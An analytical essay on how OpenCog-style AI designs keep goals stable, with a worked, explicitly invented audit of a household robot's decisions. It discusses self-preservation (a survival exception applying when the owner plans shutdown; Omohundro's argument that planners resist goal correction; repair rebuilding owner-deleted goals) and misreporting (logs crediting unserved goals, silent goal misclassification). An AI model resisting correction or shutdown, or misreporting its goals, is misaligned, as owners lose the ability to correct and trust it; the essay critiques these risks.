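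Goertzel bases his argument for stability on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. The theorem concerns a rule that moves points around a space and always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Under suitable conditions on the space, applying the rule repeatedly leads toward the same point from every starting position. Goertzel applies a probabilistic version to the whole system, treating each probability distribution over the system's possible states as a point. He argues that the metagoal makes the system's updates bring these distributions closer together on average, so the system should approach a single stable distribution in which its goals change very little.

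He describes the proofs as rough sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, rare extreme events might outweigh it, or later self-modifications might work around it. Another risk is that $d$ misses something important. If $d$ compares only the wording and weights of the goals, the robot could start counting television voices as company without $d$ registering any change.

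The argument also has a more basic gap. The metagoal compares a robot with its own past, whereas the theorem requires a comparison between any two starting points. Suppose one robot starts with a weight of 1.0 on company and another with 0.2. Each changes its weight by 0.01 in the first week and by nine-tenths of the previous change in every later week. Both robots obey the metagoal, but neither weight will ever move more than 0.1, so the two will stay at least 0.6 apart instead of converging.

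Designers may well prefer this outcome, because if the theorem applied, both robots would end up with the same distribution of goals, whatever their designers had written.

Goertzel also considers systems that can change the metagoal itself, and then systems that can change $d$ as well. These changes must also shrink, and the system uses its current $d$ to judge how much a new $d$ differs from it. This lets the system improve how it measures the similarity of goals. However, if the current $d$ ignores how the robot detects company, the system could accept a new $d$ that ignores it too.

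### Capping the size of each change

Goertzel's second aim, moderated goal evolution, lets goals keep changing but limits the pace. One version limits the change in each interval to at most a constant $k$. If $k$ is 0.01 and the robot updates its goals once a day, the weight on company could fall from 1.0 to zero in 100 days.

If the daily steps were equally likely to go up or down, they would mostly cancel, and the typical change after 100 days would be about 0.1. Moving the full distance requires a push in the same direction every day. An owner who praises the robot whenever it leaves the room could easily provide that push without meaning to.

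This version relies on Schauder's theorem, which says that a continuous map from a convex, compact set into itself has at least one point that it leaves unchanged. Goertzel translates the requirements into conditions on the system, and makes meeting them part of the metagoal:

- *Compactness*: the system's possible states stay within limits, such as those of its hardware.
- *Convexity*: a weighted average of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable.
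- *Continuity*: small changes in the system usually lead to small changes in how likely it is to behave in various ways.

The system must also search intelligently through possible self-modifications, perhaps by simulating modified copies of itself. Goertzel expects it to settle near a distribution that hardly changes from one long period to the next. The search matters because the theorem shows only that such a distribution exists, not that the system will reach it. For example, when a disc turns by 90 degrees at each step, its centre stays still, but a point on the rim keeps circling and never gets closer to the centre.

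A system's goals can keep changing even when their distribution is perfectly stable. Suppose the robot's weight on company falls from 1.0 to zero over 100 days, rises back over the next 100, and keeps repeating this. No daily step exceeds 0.01, and the long-run statistics are constant because the robot spends the same share of any 200 days at each weight. But for weeks at a time it has almost no interest in company. Goertzel accepts this kind of result for moderated evolution, where the goals may change radically while the system's way of managing them stays the same.

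He suggests that a system that has to predict how modified versions of itself will behave also has a reason to reject changes that would make it too complicated to predict. This might help human inspectors as well, although a system could understand itself in ways its owner can't follow.

In practice he favours a hybrid metagoal, which allows moderated change when conditions support it and otherwise keeps the goals stable. If the system's goals stay badly unsatisfied for a long time, it leans towards changing them even when the safety conditions aren't fully met. If neither approach seems compatible with its survival or growth, it can set both aside and modify itself more adventurously.

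These exceptions seem risky for a household robot. Its goal of company is hardest to satisfy when the owner is often away or ill, so the robot would be freest to drop the goal when it most needed to keep trying. The survival exception could also apply when the owner plans to switch the robot off permanently, so designers who adopt the hybrid would be wise to leave it out.

### MetaMo and the pull of the inputs

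MetaMo, the 2025 framework for motivation, applies the idea of contraction to its joint state of goals $G$ and modulators $M$, written $X = G \times M$. In each cycle, an appraisal step works out what the situation means for that state, and a decision step then chooses what to do. Mikeda and Goertzel give the condition on the combined update $F$ as:

$$d(F(x),\,F(y)) \le c\; d(x,\,y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c < 1$$

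Here $x$ and $y$ are any two possible states, and $\varepsilon$ is an error allowance. Unlike the metagoal, this compares two starting points.

With a $c$ of 0.9 and no error, two states that start 1.0 apart are at most about 0.12 apart after 20 updates. If a noisy party pushes the robot's state 0.2 away from where it would have been, the difference shrinks to at most about 0.024 after 20 updates without error.

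But because the goals are part of the state, differences between the starting goals fade at the same rate. Suppose two robots start with weights of 1.0 and 0 on company, and live with similar families whose reactions favour a weight of 0.3. In each update, a robot keeps nine-tenths of its current weight and adds one-tenth of 0.3. In a second version, the designers build a fixed anchor into the update rule, so the weight moves towards four-fifths of the original weight plus one-fifth of 0.3.

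| Updates | First robot, no anchor | Second robot, no anchor | First robot, anchor | Second robot, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Without the anchor, the update rule and the family determine where the two robots settle, and after 40 updates an observer could hardly tell which one had been designed to seek company. With the anchor, each robot stays close to its original weight, and disturbances to that weight still fade at the same rate. The stored copy preserves the original goal, while the contraction only brings the robot back towards the value that the rule and the inputs determine.

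The anchor has to be outside the state that MetaMo updates, because otherwise it would fade too. It also has to be protected from self-modification, which raises the same difficulty as protecting GOLEM's screen.

The condition has no separate term for inputs, so its guarantee applies most directly to two systems that receive the same inputs. Two identical robots without anchors, placed with families that favour weights of 0.3 and 0.9, would end up 0.6 apart even though each one's updates contract. In the conversational design, appraisal uses what the user has just said, the agent's memory and its current needs to describe the situation, but it does not produce a new set of goals. Mikeda and Goertzel say they have not finished connecting their scoring rule mathematically to the contraction condition, so we can't assume that their agent satisfies it.

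With an error allowance $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, two almost identical states could be 0.14 apart after three updates and 0.44 apart after 20. The agent needs a small $\varepsilon$ to keep small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour. It also needs a way of choosing actions that doesn't react sharply to small changes, since a robot that always follows its largest urge can go to a different room because of a difference of 0.001.

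### How the overgoals set the pace

MetaMo's two overgoals affect how quickly the state can change: individuation, the pull towards continuity, slows it down, and transcendence, the pull towards growth, speeds it up. In Mikeda and Goertzel's version, the agent first works out a target state $x^*$ and then moves part of the way there:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,x_t + \alpha_t\,x^*_t$$

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\,(1-g_{\text{Ind}}) + \beta_0\,g_{\text{Trans}}$$

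The agent keeps $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. If the designers choose 0.1 for $\alpha_0$ and 0.2 for $\beta_0$, a cautious agent, with individuation at 0.8 and transcendence at 0.2, moves 6% of the remaining distance to the target each turn. An adventurous agent, with those two values swapped, moves 24%. If the target stays still, the cautious agent covers 71% of the original distance in 20 turns and the adventurous one covers more than 99%.

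Blending therefore slows a change without affecting its direction, and it doesn't guarantee contraction. If the step that calculates the target multiplies every difference between two agents by 1.5, moving 10% of the way to the target each turn still increases the difference by 5% per turn, so it more than doubles in 20 turns.

The companion agent's list of goals includes both overgoals, so the blending step could change them too. If a user kept encouraging the agent to reinvent itself and this raised its transcendence, every later change would happen faster. To prevent this, designers could keep the overgoals constant or require the owner's approval to change them.

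They would probably also want separate rates for goals and modulators, since an agent can reasonably change its tone within a minute but its purpose only over months, if at all. With a shared rate of 6% per turn, an agent's arousal would need 12 turns to get at least halfway to its target, which is far too slow when a user is in distress. At 24% it would need only three turns, but the goals would change just as quickly.

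*About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, the forum note that points to the public code, presents MetaMo as a way to ensure stability, adaptability and ethical alignment in open-ended systems. Contraction can help with stability, but it doesn't make goals ethical, because it would return a robot to harmful goals as reliably as to good ones. Anyone who uses the code should check how it updates the goals and whether it keeps a protected copy of the original goals.

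### Goals that the system can repair

In 2026, Goertzel revised his metagoals to cover accidental damage as well as deliberate changes. *Goals That Grow Back* distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is *stored* if the system contains a sentence expressing it. It is *stable* if the system's deliberate self-modifications don't lead away from it. The system *possesses* the goal if, after someone deletes the sentence, its ordinary processes rebuild a goal that works in roughly the same way and has real control over behaviour.

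In his design for Hyperon, each core value has its own region of the AtomSpace, containing the goal, the memories it was learned from and the links that connect it to decisions. If the robot lost its company goal to a disk error, a repair rule could derive it again from memories of good evenings with the family. If the goal survived but lost its links to the psi-rules, another repair rule would reconnect it.

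Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far the system is from holding the goal securely. Changes and damage turn the dial up, and repair turns it down. If changes and damage add 0.06 a week and repair can remove only 0.05, the dial reaches 1.0 after 100 weeks, although it rises by only 0.01 in any one week. If repair can remove 0.07, the dial returns to zero every week. He concludes that total drift stays below a fixed ceiling only if repair outpaces changes and damage combined, and that a system should check this before each self-modification.

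This answers the main objection to capped steps, because individual changes don't have to shrink if the system has enough time to recover between them. The system needs both a checkpoint and repair, since a checkpoint alone would miss gradual damage and repair alone could not cope with a single approved change that was too large. Repair also needs attention, and an adversary could weaken a goal by depriving its repair rules of attention, so Goertzel wants to guarantee those rules a minimum share of resources.

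However, repair could undo changes the owner wants. If the owner deleted the novelty goal because the robot kept inspecting the cupboards, a system that fully possesses the goal would treat the deletion as damage and rebuild it. The designers would need to give the owner a way to remove the whole region, with its memories and links, and to mark the removal as intended. Otherwise, repair would preserve the designers' mistakes along with the good goals.

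Goertzel says that OmegaClaw systems can have goals in this sense, because their goals spread through their long-term memory and guide what they do. But he says the experiments to measure how much damage a goal can survive have yet to be run.

### Whether the goals should stay fixed

Goertzel doesn't want an AGI's goals to be permanently fixed, even if someone could build a system that way. He argues in *Open-Ended Motivations* that reward maximisation closes off possibilities because it combines the good and bad evidence about an action into a single number. An open-ended system would keep both kinds of evidence and might revise its ideas of actions and rewards. OpenCog can support this because it can store a reward function as content it can reason about. Goertzel makes individuation and self-transcendence the top-level goals and accepts that they partly contradict each other.

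People change their goals too. At 18, Goertzel thought he would never have children because they would distract him from research, but he now has five. He argues that human values are ambiguous and still developing, so copying one person's current goals into an AGI is unlikely to give it coherent goals. He thinks a person's honesty lies in habits, memories and relationships built over years, and is much harder to remove than a line in a prompt.

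These are good reasons to let a system refine its understanding of a goal, but weaker reasons to let it choose its own goals. Goertzel's change of mind about children mostly concerned him and his family, while the owner of a household robot acquired it for company and may depend on it. Goertzel himself writes that observers can often identify an open-ended system's goals in hindsight but generally can't predict which ones it will have after it transforms itself.

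He also argues that an open-ended intelligence would not cover the universe in paperclips, the standard example of a powerful AI with a foolish goal, because doing so would destroy its own individuality. He concedes that a paperclip maximiser may still be possible, but would class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, instead of a general intelligence, though this would not make it any less dangerous.

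The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced agents will tend to protect their current goals. If an agent wants company and expects to get less of it if this goal changes, it has a reason to resist the change. By this argument, a capable planner might keep its goals stable without any metagoal, but it would also resist its owner's attempts to correct them. Goertzel objects that such arguments concern idealised agents that nobody has built and properties that nobody can measure.

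The argument applies poorly to a simple OpenPsi robot, which chooses among rules for its current urges and has no rule for defending its goals. It applies better to a robot that plans by reasoning about its own future. If such a robot works out by backward chaining that it will stop seeking company once someone deletes that goal, preventing the deletion becomes a useful step towards company.

Asking a changed system whether it approves of the change doesn't settle the matter either. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel imagines a man whose husband wants radical cognitive enhancement. The husband points out that almost nobody who has had it regrets it, but the man can't tell whether this shows that enhancement is good or only that it changes what people value. Similarly, a robot that had lost interest in company would probably report that it was content.

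In another of his scenarios, an AGI considers an upgrade that has a 2% chance of destabilising it. Taking that risk once might be reasonable, because in the scenario waiting is equally dangerous. But a system that made 50 such upgrades, each with an independent 2% risk, would have a 64% chance of being destabilised at least once.

How much control the designers should keep depends on what the system can do. Goertzel's case against fixed parts concerns AGI at or above the human level, which might persuade people to remove those parts. A household robot with limited abilities can't do that. Its designers can lock the top-level goals and the programs that measure them, and let the robot improve its route planning freely. If the robot learns that one of these programs wrongly counts a television newsreader as company, it can propose a new program for the owner to approve.

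## Testing whether behaviour follows the stated goals

Locking the robot's top-level goals protects its owner only if those goals control what the robot does. The safety argument for storing goals explicitly also depends on this. An owner can check much of this by changing the goals and watching what the robot chooses, but not by reading the goals alone.

### The case for explicit goals

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) start from the view that nobody can guarantee good behaviour from an advanced AI, so designers should try to improve the odds. One of their nine proposals is a stable hierarchy of explicit goals. Designers write one or more top goals, the system derives subgoals from them, and pursuing these goals governs a "significant percentage" of its activity.

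Goertzel and Pitt recommend departing from the human mind here because human goals are hard to identify. People drop goals, hold conflicting ones, and sometimes pursue a different goal from the one they think they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt therefore treat a human "goal" as a useful description of behaviour. An engineered system can contain a goal in a more precise sense.

They also address the objection that the human brain is at least known to support moderately ethical behaviour, while nobody has much experience with minds built differently. They reply that people often behave badly, especially when they hold power without oversight, and that it is hard to predict what a humanlike motivational system would do in a different body or with far greater intelligence.

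Goertzel and Pitt conclude that explicit goals provide a "better framework" than a close copy of the brain would, and they favour open development partly because it lets outsiders find specific flaws in a design. Together these points make the case for inspectability, because outsiders can examine and correct stored goals. But Goertzel and Pitt also write that there is "no guarantee" that a system will pursue the goals in its goal system, because other processes may make it act against them.

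OpenCog's design includes some processes of this kind. It combines goal-directed activity with "spontaneous" activity, and Goertzel and Pitt suggest checking the spontaneous activity for predicted harm to the system's goals. It also has implicit goals, which are habitual patterns of activity that the attention system stores as "maps". For example, a household robot that habitually waits in the hall could have an implicit goal that is not among its stated goals.

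The larger advantage of a stored goal is probably that someone can change it and see whether behaviour changes. Researchers can't do the same with a person, such as by temporarily removing their wish for company to find out how much of their behaviour depends on it.

### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against trusting the names of such structures. He objected to AI researchers calling their programs and data structures "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces the term "wishful mnemonic" to his critique and finds the same habit in AI benchmarks, which are named after the skills researchers hope they test.

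Naming a routine after its purpose is good practice in ordinary programming. Programmers know how to sort a list, so a routine called SORT probably sorts. But an AI researcher is often trying to find out whether a program can do something, and naming the program after that ability assumes the answer. *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on misleading terms in AI research, quotes McDermott's remark that on writing GOAL "you can just feel the enormous power at your fingertips", a power he called an illusion.

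Drew McDermott proposed replacing the name of a program or one of its parts with a meaningless symbol, such as G0034, and checking whether the program still looked impressive. A researcher could also choose a name that describes what the program does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats his example of a network that records that happiness is a state of mind. The happiness node has nothing inside it, and once "state of mind" is renamed G1073, the network records only that happiness is a G1073.

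If the household robot's designers rename its company goal G0034, the goal still has a reading, a target range, a weight and links to rules. When the reading falls, the robot becomes more likely to run those rules. G0034 therefore works as a control variable, which McDermott's happiness node does not. But its connection with company now depends entirely on the program that takes the reading and on the rules that raise it. Someone who had to name the goal from that program and those rules alone might call it "time near a detected face or voice".

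McDermott's criticism shows that the evidence for a goal has to come from what the structure does in the running system, not that explicit goals are useless. OpenPsi's developers found several places where the structure did something other than what its name or stored form suggested.

### What developers found in OpenPsi

The astronaut rule that Vepstas posted in 2016 has the goal "AIML chat subsystem goal", which would fail the renaming test badly. It names the software that the rule belonged to, not a result that the rule should achieve. The demand attached to it, "AIML chat demand", is no more informative. Vepstas posted only this one rule, but the other chat rules probably had the same label. In that case, a rule for comforting someone and a rule for mocking them would appear to serve the same goal.

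His colleagues replied about the format of the rules and how to find the right one quickly, but nobody commented on the label. Replacing it would have meant sorting 200,000 rules by purpose, which would have taken one person about 14 working weeks even at ten seconds a rule.

In that discussion, Vepstas also raised the problem of the unordered link, which mixes a rule's action with its context. Geisweiller answered that a program could identify the action by the type of link at its start. Vepstas replied that the program would still have to examine every part of the rule, which he considered inelegant but acceptable.

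Three years later, ferrouswheel found a separate index, the `openpsi_cache`, which made the problem more serious. It caused trouble when a program switched between AtomSpaces, and because only OpenPsi used it, Vepstas wrote that "everyone else is kept in the dark".

The developer amebel explained that the index saved time, because OpenPsi would otherwise have to search for the parts of each rule in every decision cycle. He proposed attaching the same information to the rule as values, which other programs could read. His proposal is compatible with Geisweiller's "do" marker, but he pointed out that with the marker alone, OpenPsi would still have to parse every rule in every cycle. The discussion doesn't link to any code that made either change.

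With a private index, the selector may use a different version of the rules from the one in the AtomSpace. An owner who deletes the "follow visitor" rule from the AtomSpace can't assume that it has also been removed from the index.

Even when the data is readable, people need an explanation of the program that uses it. Vepstas, who had been working with OpenPsi rules since at least 2016, said in 2019 that he "never had a very clear idea of how open-psi worked". When a colleague explained how OpenPsi selected rules, Vepstas said the explanation belonged in the documentation.

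*OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* disputes the existing documentation's assumption that an action serves every goal that at least one rule uses it to achieve.

Suppose the robot has two rules with the action "go to the hall". One serves the energy goal when the charger is in the hall, and the other serves the company goal when the family is at home. The urges are 0.1 for energy and 0.5 for company. If the charger is in the hall but the house is empty, only the energy rule's context holds, so going to the hall should count for 0.1. A selector that added the urges of all related goals would count it as 0.6. The robot would then be much more likely to go to the hall, and its log might list company among the goals it had served.

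The participant who answered ferrouswheel's question about this assumption did not defend or correct it. A fairly simple correction might be to have the selector count a goal only if a rule links the action to that goal and the rule's context currently holds.

### When readable goals determine behaviour

An owner can work out from the stored goals which needs the robot will put first, apart from the random part of its choices, if five conditions hold:

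- every action passes through the goals;
- the selector uses the goals and rules in the form in which the AtomSpace stores them;
- each goal's measurement tracks what its name refers to;
- the robot's beliefs about which actions serve which goals are accurate;
- attention does not override the priorities that the goals set.

OpenCog's 2016 robot prototype did not meet the first condition. According to *World Models*, a small separate rule engine handled spoken commands such as "look left", and the robot performed them "without question". The developers intended to replace this engine with OpenPsi, but in the prototype the robot's goals had no influence on whether it obeyed. This hardly matters when the command is to turn its head, but a household robot built this way would leave its charger whenever a child called it, even if its battery was almost flat.

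Designers will want some exceptions to this condition, such as an emergency stop that works whatever the robot's goals are. They can list these exceptions next to the goals so that the owner knows which actions the goals don't explain.

The prototype had a related bug. When it recognized a command to change its expression, it updated its self-model even if the robot never performed the action. An inspector who relied on that model could record a smile the robot never made. According to the draft, data stored in program code instead of Atoms is also "invisible" to OpenCog's reasoning and learning processes. An inspector who queries only the AtomSpace would miss that data too.

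The measurement condition was not met when a television satisfied the robot's demand for company. Agents with symbolic plans can have the same problem at every step. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), which discusses language-model agents with explicit graphs of goals, names "silent goal misclassification" as the most dangerous failure. The language model marks a prerequisite as satisfied when it isn't, or fails to recognise that the agent has achieved a goal. The agent can then carry out the rest of the plan correctly while relying on a false entry.

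A robot's beliefs can become outdated, as with the broken charger, and attention can reverse the order of two urges, as with the talkative visitor. The assumption about related goals also produces false beliefs about how to achieve a goal, even in a robot with plenty of recent experience.

Small failures add up across the five conditions. If each condition held in 95% of decisions and the failures were independent, all five would hold in only 77% of decisions.

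### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose an auditor saves 1,000 situations from several weeks of the household robot's life and presents them to a copy of its software in a simulator. The auditor can rerun the same situations after each change. Someone who has not seen the robot's goals sorts the copy's choices by whether the actions tend to lead to charging, company or novelty. Sorting them by the goals named in the rules would assume what the audit is meant to test.

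For each situation, the auditor calculates the urges from the stored readings, ranges and weights, and predicts that the robot will act on the largest one. OpenPsi chooses partly at random, so even a robot that followed its goals would sometimes do something else. Suppose the auditor calculates that a robot choosing in proportion to its urges would match the prediction about 800 times. The actual count would rarely differ from that by more than 25 through chance alone.

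All the numbers in this audit are invented.

| Test | Expected from the goals alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the choices | 800 matches | 620 matches |
| Double the weight on company | 140 more company choices | 60 more company choices |
| Delete the novelty goal | Novelty choices fall from 150 to nearly 0 | They fall to 70 |
| Disable attention by giving every rule the same STI | 800 matches | 740 matches |
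| Run the robot in other homes | Company reading agrees with observers | Reading rises after 300 choices, but observers confirm company after only 180 |
| Repeat the prediction after a month of learning | 620 matches, as before | 530 matches |

The robot scored 620 matches, 180 fewer than expected, and that shortfall is far too large to be due to chance. But a robot could also score 620 if its goals had no effect on its choices. Suppose energy was the most urgent demand in 620 of the 1,000 situations, and a second robot went to its charger every time, regardless of its goals. Its choices would match in those 620 situations.

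Doubling the weight on company has different effects on the two robots. The second robot still goes to its charger every time, so either its selector ignores the stored weight or something else completely outweighs it. The first robot chooses company more often, but the increase is less than half the expected amount, so its stored weight affects its choices but some other factor also has a strong influence. If doubling the weight on company had produced more charging, the auditor could look for an action that the software wrongly credited to both goals.

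The auditor should also try lower weights and change the other demands. A robot might respond properly to its energy goal, which has a good sensor and a few clear rules, but hardly respond to its conversation goal, which has thousands of vaguely labelled rules.

After the auditor deletes the novelty goal, the robot still makes 70 choices that look like exploring. The auditor then restarts the software, so that it has to rebuild any private index from the edited database, and the number falls to 25. The other 45 choices probably depended on something the running program had kept in memory. The remaining 25 could come from a subgoal, such as inspecting the cupboards, which the auditor can delete next. Some of them may serve another goal and just happen to look like exploring.

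Behaviour may also continue after a goal is deleted if the designers followed Goertzel and Pitt's advice to embed each top goal in a network of related concepts. If the network describes the goal well enough, it could influence the system in much the same way after the goal is gone. If the designers did this on purpose, the continued behaviour isn't a software fault. The owner still needs to know that deleting one Atom won't remove the motive, so the auditor should write down the expected result before deleting anything.

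Giving every rule the same STI disables the effect of attention, and the robot then matches the prediction 740 times. Attention therefore accounted for 120 of the 180 missing matches. If attention also explains the weak response to the company weight, doubling that weight again with equal STI should produce a rise much closer to 140.

The other 60 missing matches may not be faults, because the prediction used only the goals and ignored obstacles such as closed doors or empty houses. Suppose that in 40 of these cases the robot had no workable way to serve its most urgent demand. It was then sensible for the robot to do something else, and the remaining 20 are within the range of chance. If far more matches had still been unaccounted for, the auditor would compare the stored strengths with fresh success rates, because a robot that wrongly believed its charger was broken would also avoid it,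 even with equal STI.

Disabling attention is practical for a few dozen movement rules but not for a very large rule store. At the speed Vepstas measured for the chat rules, evaluating all 200,000 of them for each of 1,000 decisions would take more than ten days.

**New contexts.** The auditor lets the robot make 1,000 decisions in several other homes. It matches the prediction 615 times, so the first test would detect no change. But the company reading rises after 300 of its choices, and observers agree that somebody had company after only 180 of them, compared with 285 of 300 in the original home. The reading no longer tracks company, perhaps because these families leave the television on. The earlier tests could not reveal this because the auditor calculated the predictions from the same faulty reading.

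If the observers agreed with the reading but the matches fell to 450, the auditor would suspect that the rules suited only the first home. For example, "Wait in the hall" is a good rule for finding company in a house where everyone walks through the hall, but it might not work in another house.

After the robot has been learning for a month, the auditor repeats the test on the original 1,000 situations with an updated copy of the software. The stored goals and weights are unchanged, but the number of matches has fallen by 90. Only this comparison over time can distinguish drift from a gap that was there from the start. To find the cause, the auditor can restore the old truth values, then the old subgoals, then the old attention links, one at a time. If restoring the truth values brings the number of matches back to about 615, the robot's new beliefs caused the change.

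Those beliefs may be improvements. If the family moved the charger during the month, the saved situations no longer match the house, and a robot that has learnt the new layout could score worse on them, so the auditor needs a new set of situations as well as the old one.

Even a good result on all six tests would not rule out rare dangerous actions. A robot that does nothing dangerous in 1,000 decisions could still, in the long run, act dangerously in up to about 3 of every 1,000. If it makes a decision every minute, that could mean about four dangerous actions a day. The designers would need to test dangerous situations separately.

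### Published tests

It is unclear whether anyone has published an audit like this of OpenPsi. Cai and his colleagues judged the model by its emotions, so their experiments don't qualify. Goertzel and Pitt wrote in 2012 that their work with virtual agents was mainly about understanding how demands interact and influence behaviour. That aim is close to changing one demand and watching the result, but they left open whether general principles would emerge. They also noted that they had not chosen demands such as affiliation specifically to make the agents friendly.

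OpenPsi's own software tests can show that the code accepts a rule, but not that the rule helps an agent achieve its goal. While working on the rule format, ferrouswheel came across a test rule that listed a constant among its variables and had an action variable with no counterpart in the context. Vepstas said the constant made no sense there. ferrouswheel decided to assume the rule meant something "until I discover it doesn't".

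Experimenters have gone further with language-model agents by switching the agents' goals partway through a task. To do the same with OpenPsi, researchers would first have to get its abandoned code running. Deleting a goal would then be a good first test, because it needs only one edit, a restart and an independent record of what the agent does.
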